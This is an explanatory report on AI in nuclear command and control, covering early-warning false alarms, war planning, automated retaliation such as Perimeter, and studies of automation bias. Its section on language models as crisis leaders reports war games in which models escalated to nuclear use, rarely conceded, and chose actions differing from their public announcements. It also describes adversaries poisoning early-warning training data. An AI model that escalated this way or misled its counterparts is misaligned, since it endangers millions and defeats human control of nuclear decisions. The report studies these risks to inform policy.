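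The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that an adversary could also distort early warning by tampering with training data or inputs. Even without access to the software, a state could regularly launch several missiles at once in exercises, until a model that kept learning from new data came to treat such salvos as harmless. The Federation's memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests would show how people use the tool, but could not show whether it would recognise a real attack.

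### The faulty chip of June 1980

Better classification would not have prevented all the serious alarms that Hart and Goldwater list. Of the four threat assessment conferences, one followed the radar's mistake about the rocket body, which a good classifier might have corrected. Another followed a real Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles, one of which had an unusual predicted landing area. The other two began in NORAD's own computers and communications equipment. Four cases from 1979 and 1980 are a small sample, but they show that an alarm can start outside the sensors.

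The last of these false alarms is the best documented. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD, whose computers supplied the display, had no sign of an attack. To check the lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip had been changing some of the zeros to twos.

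An AI filter on the satellite data would have made no difference, because the sensors had correctly reported nothing and the error entered afterwards. An algorithm at Strategic Air Command that read only the messages from NORAD would have falsely detected missiles. To recognise the error, it would have needed the three pieces of evidence that persuaded the staff within minutes that the alarm was false: the sensors themselves showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts displayed different numbers. With all three, it could perhaps have spotted the fault in seconds, but someone would first have had to think of connecting it to the other command posts' displays.

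The actual remedies were simpler and did not require software that learns. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and installed a screen showing what it was sending to others. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before alerting the bombers. The senators raised the harder question of whether the staff could have recognised a real attack if bad data had come first. An attacker who could insert such data would have a strong reason to do so.

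### Who gets the minutes saved

The Federation's memo says that AI could give decision-makers more time by processing large volumes of sensor data, but it gives no figure. Blair's timeline allows a rough estimate. Three minutes pass between the satellite's detection and the first report of confidence, so software that did this work instantly could save at most three minutes. The next five minutes are largely spent reaching the president and his advisers, mostly by telephone.

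The radar cannot detect a missile until it comes into view, so if officers reached the president three minutes sooner, he would have only satellite data as evidence of the attack during those minutes. He could still use the time to move to safety, call the Russian president, or bring in advisers, who sometimes fail to join exercises in time.

A minute saved after the radar detects the missiles would be more useful, because he could spend it weighing evidence from both kinds of sensor. Blair allows five minutes for detection and confirmation by radar. There is no public figure for how much of that time is spent on analysis that AI could shorten.

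Past gains in warning time were much larger and came from new sensors. According to the National Security Archive, the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning, and infrared satellites gave 25 to 30. AI cannot add that much warning time for ballistic missiles, since satellites already detect them about a minute after launch.

Leaders may not use the time AI saves to deliberate. The president's deadline is minute 17 because the land-based missiles must launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. Commanders could use extra minutes to launch with a wider margin, or could expect a decision sooner because the information came sooner. Saltini and colleagues write that STRATCOM sees AI as a way to ensure quicker decisions, which is a different aim from giving leaders longer to deliberate. Richter and Tom find both aims in China, where some analysts expect AI to give leaders more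 time while military doctrine emphasizes fast reaction. A Chinese military researcher received praise for removing security measures that slowed down command and control.

Conventional missile defence also pushes designers towards speed. The Defense Innovation Unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two, a difference that matters a great deal when intercepting a missile but hardly at all for a president's decision. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects this kind of AI with wars in which crews must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors.

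A government could reserve time for the president to decide by writing it into its procedures. For example, it might forbid officers to ask him for a decision until radar data arrive, except where no radar covers the missile's path. That rule would protect his time with or without AI, but the country would lose some land-based missiles if the data arrived late or an attack had destroyed the radar.

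### Software that can only question an alarm

Designers could let AI raise an alarm by itself, or only let it question an alarm that the existing system has raised. The second option is attractive because the AI could not start a crisis. If it mistook a forest fire for a missile, nothing would happen unless the existing sensors and software had made the same mistake.

A system that looks for signs that an alarm is false must not suppress the alarm. A noise filter that discards a signal before anyone sees it can hide a real attack, just as triage software can bury an important picture. The system would leave the alarm on the screen and add the reason to doubt it, for example that the heat source had not moved or that only one command post was receiving the report.

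Suppose that the AI flags 90 percent of false alarms as doubtful, mistakenly flags 5 percent of genuine ones, and makes errors independently of the sensors. On the earlier figures, an alarm from one sensor has a 1 percent chance of being genuine, and a flag lowers that chance to about 1 in 1,800. If both sensors have reported an attack, a flag lowers the chance only from 99.99 percent to about 99.8 percent. The AI would therefore be most useful in the first ten minutes, before the radar reports, and officers should give its flags much less weight afterwards.

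By the same arithmetic, the restriction is slightly less safe than it sounds. When the AI raises no objection to a single sensor's alarm, the chance that the alarm is genuine rises from 1 percent to almost 9 percent. Officers would be right to treat the lack of an objection as some evidence of an attack, but in a crisis they might give it much more weight than that. Engineers would also struggle to establish the 5 percent figure, because they would need data from real attacks to measure how often the AI objects to a genuine alarm.

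If an AI wrongly doubts a real attack, the harm depends on which response it delays. An AI objection should not hold up reversible measures, such as starting bomber engines or moving the president to safety. Hart and Goldwater considered the bomber alert of June 1980 prudent. An objection could reasonably delay a launch, because launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If the attack were real, the United States might lose its silos and perhaps the people with authority to respond, but probably not its submarines. In Blair's timeline, the submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed.

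A false alarm matters less on a conventional battlefield, where it may only send soldiers to a shelter for a few minutes, while a missed missile can kill soldiers who had no warning. The 2011 instruction therefore accepted more false reports in battlefield warning to gain speed, and counted a missed missile as "mission failure". AI that can raise an alarm makes sense for battlefield warning, but nuclear warning, which uses the same satellites, had to be unambiguous.

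Governments with smaller or more vulnerable nuclear forces have more to fear from a missed attack. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. It found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about attacks that a system might fail to detect. Wehsener and colleagues report a similar concern in the Russian military. Such governments have more reason to want AI that can raise alarms, and their rivals could not reliably find out whether they had installed it.

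## War planning, targeting and advice to leaders

Whether a missile is on its way is a question of fact, even if officers cannot answer it in time. Planners and advisers answer questions of fact too, such as whether a bomber has enough fuel to reach its target, but they also have to judge how a rival government would respond to a strike and whether the strike is worth its consequences. AI could help with all of this work, but people could check only some of its output.

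### How a nuclear option is made

American planning starts with the president's written guidance on what nuclear weapons are for. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn this guidance into detailed instructions, which STRATCOM's planners use to write war plans over months or years. The planners list possible targets, choose aim points and assign weapons using the damage expectancy calculation. They also time the strikes so that one explosion doesn't destroy the next incoming weapon, and plot bomber routes around air defences. Lawyers and senior officials review the work before the president is given a small set of options. Because the plans are secret, outsiders know more about how they are made than about what they contain.

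In a crisis, planners usually adapt these options. They might remove targets near a capital, so that a government survives to negotiate, or replace weapons that have broken down. If nobody foresaw the crisis, they may have to build an option within hours. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to make targeting more adaptive by updating and re-ranking targets as intelligence arrives. They consider this a secondary use, behind warning and decision support. They also note that STRATCOM, in its 2025 statement to Congress, called AI "central" to modernising NC3, partly for decision support.

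### Which answers planners could check

Software could take on five tasks in this process, and planners can check only part of each.

| Task | What planners can check | What they cannot check in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating routes and weapon effects | Fuel, timing and terrain; blast, against records of past tests | Fires and fallout from many explosions at once |
| Selecting targets | Whether a site exists and what is there | Whether destroying it would achieve the president's aim |
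| Predicting an adversary's response | Earlier forecasts about smaller crises | The response to a nuclear strike |
| Drafting options | Whether the forces are available and the option follows the guidance | Whether a better option is missing |
| Recommending an option | Whether the argument fits the known facts | Which risks and deaths are worth accepting |

Route planning is the easiest of these tasks to hand over to AI. A computer may take a long time to find the best route among thousands, but a planner can quickly confirm that the chosen route stays within the aircraft's range and avoids the known radars. The planner may not be able to prove that no better route exists, but a slightly worse route is tolerable.

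Target selection also involves calculation, but it depends on judgements about what each target is worth. A planner might have one weapon left, with a 0.58 chance of destroying a missile base or a 0.80 chance of destroying a command bunker. If the base is worth 10 points and the bunker 8, software that multiplies value by probability ranks the bunker higher, by 6.4 to 5.8. If the base is worth 12 points, it ranks the base higher, by about 7.0 to 6.4. Anyone can check the multiplication, but the points are a judgement about what matters in a war. A learned system might infer them from earlier plans and never display them. It would then reproduce past planners' preferences without any evidence that their plans would have worked, since nobody has ever carried one out.

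Predictions of how an adversary would respond have even less evidence to support them. Japan, the only country to suffer a nuclear attack, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1945. If a president would accept a limited strike only when the risk of nuclear retaliation was below 10 percent, a model that put the risk at 5 percent would support the strike, and one that put it at 20 percent would not. The models' records on trade disputes or border clashes might show which was the better forecaster in general, but not which was right about the risk of nuclear retaliation.

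### Language models as crisis leaders

A language model will predict a rival's response or recommend a strike if someone asks it to. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in war games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models, and in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) Payne tested three later ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a more elaborate game.

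Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender through conventional war to all-out nuclear attack. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that made the move was told it was unintended.

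| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so 7 percent means a single appearance. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of the accident rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but makes clear in his results section that only Gemini did so deliberately. The figures for tactical use may also be somewhat high. A threat of strategic attack ranks above tactical use on the ladder, so a model that went straight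 to such a threat would apparently be counted as crossing the tactical threshold without firing anything.

Even so, the models were much readier to use nuclear weapons than any government has been since 1945. They never chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios.

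The script probably accounts for some of the aggression. The models' instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and in one scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Every game also had a winner, whereas both governments can lose a real nuclear war.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, came closer to testing advice. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models chose from a fixed list of actions to recommend to a named country. The researchers asked every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to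 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

These results look far milder than Payne's, partly because they are rates per answer and his are rates per game. His games averaged about 16 turns. Over 16 turns, a model with an independent 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28 percent of games. To reach 80 percent, it would need a chance of about 10 percent per turn. The difference in counting therefore explains only part of the gap. Different models, and a game in which the opponent retaliates, may explain the rest.

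The more practical finding for a military staff is that the advice often changed between runs. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who each asked the same question once might therefore bring the president different recommendations, such as making a nuclear threat or responding diplomatically.

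The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of the recommendations to North Korea and 10 percent of those to the United States. Some such differences may be reasonable, because countries have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Wording had a smaller effect. When the researchers added that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

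Staff could ask a model each question many times and report the spread of answers. This would reveal the instability but not which answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

### From a game to a briefing

Simulations like these are useful for showing that a model's behaviour in one test may not carry over to another. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it cautious to the point of passivity. The simulations also give reason not to assume that a model shares human reluctance to use nuclear weapons just because it can describe that reluctance fluently.

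These studies cannot show how often a president would receive such advice or follow it. A military system would have its own instructions and documents, and officers would probably edit its output before it reached a leader. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The models in Payne's games were playing leaders, and a model might behave differently as an adviser. The fixed list of options in the CSIS study left out things a real adviser might well suggest, such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

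Jensen and colleagues also didn't give their scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have made fewer nuclear threats or agreed more often. The nearest comparison is a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts a US–China war game without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. Together, the studies support the modest conclusion that a single answer from a language model is not a sound basis for advice on nuclear use. They don't estimate the probability that AI advice would cause a nuclear war.

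### Too much trust and too little

Bad advice does harm only if people act on it. In the tabletop exercises described earlier, players often discounted what AI told them, but those exercises were not controlled experiments. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a controlled experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants were members of the public.

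Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they told participants that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

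Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners tend to distrust AI slightly, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people who know it well judge it better.

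That reading is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. The participants also had good reason to listen to almost any adviser. In practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than tossing a coin.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers much less often than the public, although the paper gives two different sets of figures, 14 percent against 23 percent in one place and 6.5 percent against 11.6 percent in another. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers for a well-tested adviser as for one still in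 training, and whether the adviser was an AI system or a person made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help officers trust it to the right degree. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they had more reason to keep their first answer. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public sample, and had more experience with AI. In the easier rounds, where participants could identify the aircraft by looking carefully, the young members of the public followed wrong AI advice 9 percent of the time.

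Too little trust in automated systems, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can be as deadly as too much. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

*AI nuclear integration* describes an experiment closer to nuclear decisions, which put 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a satellite warning in 1983. An AI system told them that a nuclear attack was likely, while warning data they could read for themselves suggested otherwise. The researcher says the results support the worry that people would trust the AI over their own reasoning. But a survey cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack, and 113 people is a small sample.

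In all of these tasks, participants could inspect something for themselves. Advice about whether to retaliate has no correct answer to check it against, so it's hard even to say how much trust would be too much. Using one tool for both kinds of task raises a further worry. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. After a planning program had calculated fuel correctly for ten years, officers might trust it for that and could easily extend the same trust to its forecast of an enemy's reaction, especially if both appeared on one screen with the same number of decimal places.

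### Epistemic capture

In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Washington, 11 September 2026), Shanahan argues that the most advanced AI models increase automation bias and also bring "epistemic capture", which he calls "more insidious and potentially more dangerous". He warns more broadly that the most serious risks to nuclear operations may come from AI changing the information around commanders and "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over weapons.

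Epistemic capture most naturally means that a staff gets so much of its picture of the world from AI that it has nothing left to compare that picture with. This differs from automation bias, in which an officer has a satellite photograph that contradicts the AI's summary but believes the summary anyway. A captured officer never sees the photograph, because the software that wrote the summary also selected which pictures to show. Even an alert, well-trained and sceptical officer may therefore see no reason to doubt the summary.

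The aircraft experiments could not have detected this, because participants always saw the plane and gave an answer before they received any advice. A president who begins with an AI summary has no earlier answer to defend. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't solve the problem, because that person approves or rejects a proposal using information the system supplied.

One defence would be to have a second team work from the original reports, without the AI's summary, and compare conclusions. That is expensive and slow, and the team must still know how to do the work. There is also pressure to use fewer staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system with only 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those were conventional targets, and the reduction in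 staff is impressive. But 20 people cannot redo by hand what 2,000 used to do, and after a few years there may be nobody who remembers how.

Losing skill would probably make automation bias worse too. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, each additional practice round that a person got right lowered the chance of changing an answer after AI advice by about one percentage point. The effect was small and the task was simple, and there appears to be no public study of skill loss among nuclear planners. The concern is still reasonable, because planners have no experience of nuclear war to learn from and must rely on exercises and on building plans. If software builds the plans, they lose much of that practice. STRATCOM could require its planners to produce some options by hand each year, much as airlines have pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

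### The case in favour

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) criticizes published opinion on AI in nuclear operations for being mostly negative and covering only a small part of what analysts should discuss. The benefits for planning are easy to overlook, partly because they are less dramatic than the prospect of a model choosing nuclear war.

The most convincing use of AI in war planning is catching errors. Software could detect that two weapons would arrive too close together, that a targeted building has since become a hospital, or that an option violates the president's written guidance. It would not have to recommend anything or predict how anyone would behave. A planner can check each warning, and a false one would only take up some time. If human reviewers missed one error in ten and the software missed two in ten, together they would miss only one in fifty, provided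 their misses were independent.

AI might also widen the range of options. Staff officers under pressure may offer variations on the plan they already have, while a model can produce dozens of alternatives in a minute, including diplomatic ones. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed answers and write their own. The models tended to combine options or attach conditions, for example by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure. But the models in Payne's games had eight ways to make a concession and never used any of them. A model can therefore produce a long list that leaves out a whole kind of response, and the length of the list may make the omission harder to notice.

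The claim that AI would reduce groupthink is weaker. *AI In The Line Of Fire* lists groupthink among five mental traps in decisions about engaging targets, along with overreliance, information overload, misperception and unrecognised bias. A program could generate objections to the senior officer's preferred option without anyone risking their career. But the group it advises usually writes the question. If its members already believe that the country's survival is at stake, they will say so in the prompt, and such statements were part of what made three models more likely to recommend nuclear options in the CSIS study. The group may also accept mainly advice it already agrees with, as some players in Saltini's exercises did. A model would be more useful for criticism if someone outside the group wrote the question and the group had to answer the objections in writing.

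These benefits are easiest to obtain in peacetime, when planners have months to examine a suggestion and discard it. They also depend on planners forming their own view first and using the software to supplement their work. Planners may gradually lose their skills if they ask AI for the plan instead of asking it to find faults in their own.

### Choosing from an AI-made list

Software that selects which options a president sees limits the president's choice, even if a human makes the final decision, as officials often promise. If the software generated 200 possible responses and displayed three, it would have eliminated 197 before the president chose.

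Presidents already choose from lists of options that other people have made. In the seven minutes that Blair's timeline allows, a president could hardly write a new war plan, whether people or an AI had written the existing ones. Anyone who thinks a president makes a real decision today therefore needs a reason to think that choosing from an AI-made list would be different.

One reason is that the president can question the people who made the list. An officer can say which options the staff dropped and why, and is accountable for the answer. A language model can also give reasons if asked, but they may not be the reasons that produced the ranking. Another reason is that a human staff works from guidance that the president or a predecessor approved, and officials have debated the options for months. If they have examined an AI-drafted list just as thoroughly, its origin matters much less.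 If the software writes the list during the crisis, officials will not have debated the options beforehand.

A slower crisis gives a president more time to consider options. In October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, many of President Kennedy's advisers first leaned towards air strikes. He chose a naval blockade after several days of discussion. AI might have helped by including a blockade in a list of options on the first morning. But it could also have ended the search for alternatives too early by presenting three polished air-strike plans.

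The test by Jensen and colleagues shows, on a small scale, how a fixed list of options can hide the answer a model would otherwise give. With only the fixed options available, the models nearly always selected one. When the researchers added "None of the above", the models selected it in 19 percent of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list of "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" had left out.

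A president has made the decision in a meaningful sense, even if he didn't think of the options himself, if he could have rejected the whole list, knew what waiting would involve, and had some information that didn't come from the system that wrote the options. Without those conditions, his order would still be lawful and his responsibility, but the software would have determined much of the decision beforehand. Planners could help by putting "wait" on every list and keeping a record of the options the software excluded. The president's advisers could use that record to reopen the choice in a crisis that lasts days. For a seven-minute decision, they would have to review the options and the software's reasons for excluding others before the crisis began, because they would have no time to read the record during it.

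## Launch decisions and the execution of orders

Whether people or software wrote the list of options, the president has to choose one, someone has to turn that choice into a valid order, and other people have to carry it out. Debates about AI and "the launch" often fail to separate these acts, although software could take over one without the others.

### Deciding, authorising and carrying out

Deciding means judging that a nuclear weapon should be used and choosing the target and time. Authorising means giving the order in a form that proves it came from someone entitled to give it. In the United States, this step begins with the president's identification codes and ends with the emergency action message. Carrying out the order covers everything from the crew's check of that message to the warhead's arrival. US doctrine assigns deciding to the decision-making function and carrying out the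 order to force direction, but has no separate function for authorising.

Each act can go wrong while the others work. A president misled by a false alarm can give a valid order that crews follow exactly. A thief with stolen codes could send an order that passes every check even though nobody entitled to decide on a launch had done so.

Software already does much of the work of executing a launch order. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, date American and Soviet work on automating message traffic and weapon guidance to the 1960s. Once a Minuteman leaves its silo, its onboard computer measures the missile's motion and steers it towards coordinates that people loaded beforehand. The computer works out only how to reach the target. It cannot decide whether to attack or choose a different target, and engineers can check its work in test flights. By contrast, a weapon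 that searched for mobile launchers after it was fired, and picked which vehicle to hit, would be making part of the targeting decision.

Missile crews have little discretion either, since a matching code makes an order valid. Replacing them with a remote switch would make a government's orders more certain to take effect, which is the "always" half of the always/never requirement. But it would weaken the "never" half by removing the last people who might notice that a valid order made no sense.

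### What is known about Perimeter

The best-known attempt to automate more than this is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Published accounts of it rest largely on books and interviews, so the details are uncertain.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that a person had to activate. Once active, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

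On this account, the machine established two facts and transferred authority, but a person still decided whether to launch. The machine also relied on detecting an explosion, which is harder to mistake than a missile warning. Sunlight on a satellite's sensor can cause a false missile warning, but it cannot produce the ground shaking and radiation of a nuclear explosion. Leaders who trusted Perimeter would have had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. The system could still have gone wrong if, for example, a Soviet weapon had exploded by accident during a communications failure.

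The main dispute is over how much the official in the bunker had to decide. Lowther and McGiffin quote a book by the journalist David Hoffman, according to which Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the Soviet leadership gave the order. If that was an order to switch the system on, perhaps no person had to make a decision between the explosion and the launch. It may instead have been an order to fire that was then carried out automatically, which fits the account by Schwartz and Horowitz. Even an official with formal authority may have had standing instructions that left him no real choice.

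Perimeter's present condition is also unclear. Lowther and McGiffin cite an interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, said the system was working and had been improved. Schwartz and Horowitz write only that it may still be active in some form. They describe the original system as rule-based, and neither article offers evidence that Russia has since added machine learning.

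### The argument for an American automated response

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own, partly because warning times have shrunk. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but land-based missiles take about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy command posts before anyone detected the missiles.

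A strike like that might kill the president or leave the survivors too confused to respond. A rival who expected this might think a first strike worth the risk. Lowther and McGiffin propose that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose a fitting response from the approved options, and direct the forces. In an article that the Russian outlet RTVI summarised, the political scientist Nathan Orlando says the main attraction of any such system is the certainty that retaliation would go ahead even if part of the command system had stopped working.

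Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". Their own article is more hesitant. They present AI as the fourth of four options. The first is mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, and the second is a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack. The third is new deployments that would leave Russia and China equally short of time and so push them to negotiate. They concede that AI's failures are "numerous" and that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars. They say their main concern is the shrinking time to respond to an attack, whichever option the United States chooses.

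Still, the system they describe would go further than Perimeter probably did.

| Arrangement | Deciding | Authorising | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US practice | The president, during the crisis | The president's codes and the Pentagon's command centre | Crews, then automatic guidance |
| Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it | An official in a bunker, after leaders activate the system | The machine transfers authority to the official | Reportedly automated |
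| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal | The president sets responses in advance; software judges which one applies | Software, under the president's advance approval | Software directs the forces |

Under the proposal, a president would decide only what to do if a specified event happened. Software would judge whether it had happened, and early-warning computers have already given false warnings of attack.

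### Warning time, false alarms and submarines

In *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) disputes the claim that new weapons have changed the problem. He points out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long path than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives a president more time, though its point of impact is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, threatens coastal cities and ports but cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a real danger to Washington, but they have been for decades.

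O'Brien is more convincing about what is new than about how safe Washington is, since he accepts that cruise missiles may always be able to reach it. But automation would not solve that problem. Software can react before impact only if a sensor has detected the missile, and Lowther and McGiffin worry most about missiles that sensors might miss. An automated system could respond to those only after the first explosions. Speed would matter much less by then, and the remaining question would be whether anyone could still give an order.

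If the system did respond before impact, a false alarm could start a war. O'Brien doubts that software could cope with the data it would receive. The program that mastered the board game Go, which Lowther and McGiffin mention, had complete and accurate information about the board. In a crisis, an adversary would feed false information to American sensors, and fighting might destroy some of them. It would be dangerous for the system to treat each lost signal as a sign of attack, but if it ignored such losses, it might do no better than the people it replaced. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that a system making this decision would have to resist deliberate manipulation of its inputs, which engineers have found very hard to build.

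Some invented numbers can illustrate how reliable the system would have to be. If the yearly chance of a surprise attack on the United States were 1 in 10,000 and automation halved it, automation would prevent an average of one attack every 20,000 years. If a war started by mistake would be as bad as one started on purpose, the system would have to launch falsely less than once in 20,000 years to do more good than harm. To be 95 percent confident of that from operating experience alone, engineers would need about 60,000 years without a false launch. Switching the system on only in a crisis would reduce the time in which it could launch falsely, but it would then be running in the conditions engineers understand least.

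Submarines weaken the case for deciding quickly. The United States always has some at sea, where they would survive a surprise attack on the mainland. They could retaliate hours or days later, after people had confirmed what happened. But their crews would still need an order or some other authority to fire, and Lowther and McGiffin are right that surviving weapons are not enough if nobody can authorize their use.

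### Officers instead of software

A president can also prepare for his own death by delegating authority to people. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, and letters of last resort. British prime ministers write these letters of instruction to their submarine commanders, who open them only if the government appears to have been destroyed.

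Delegation is also dangerous, because an officer with authority to launch might use it without good reason, or take a broken radio link as a sign that the capital has been destroyed. But a submarine is hard for an enemy to find, so its commander doesn't face a six-minute deadline. The commander can try another frequency, listen for civilian broadcasts and wait. Software could follow a similar checklist, but only for situations its designers anticipated.

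Supporters of automation could reply that officers might refuse to kill millions of people once deterrence had failed, and that a rival might count on this. The rival would be reckless to do so. If four submarine commanders each had a 20 percent chance of refusing, and decided independently, the chance that all four refused would be about 1 in 600. Automation would remove even that small chance, but it would also prevent officers from refusing to launch when the reported attack was not real.

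Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, questioned whether the difference matters by the time authority has passed to a surviving colonel, since the catastrophe has already happened. That is a fair point about a war in progress, but it doesn't apply when the leaders are alive and only the communications have failed. A person's doubts would be most valuable in that situation.

### States with more vulnerable forces

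A state with few submarines, or none that it trusts, has a stronger reason to automate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways. ChinaTalk's summary of its discussion says that Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated chain of command.

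A system like Perimeter helps a state more when the main threat is to its leaders than when it is to its weapons, because retaliation requires both weapons that survive and an order that reaches them. For example, if each weapon has a 90 percent chance of surviving a first strike but the order has only a 50 percent chance of getting out, each weapon has a 45 percent chance of being used in retaliation. A system that increased the order's chance to 95 percent would raise that figure to about 86 percent. If only 10 percent of the weapons would survive, the same system would raise it from 5 percent to just under 10 percent.

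A state with vulnerable weapons would therefore gain little from a machine that waits for an explosion. It would want one that fires before the enemy's missiles land, which is the kind most exposed to false alarms. Short distances add to the pressure. Orlando mentions India and Pakistan, whose leaders would have much less time to decide than an American president.

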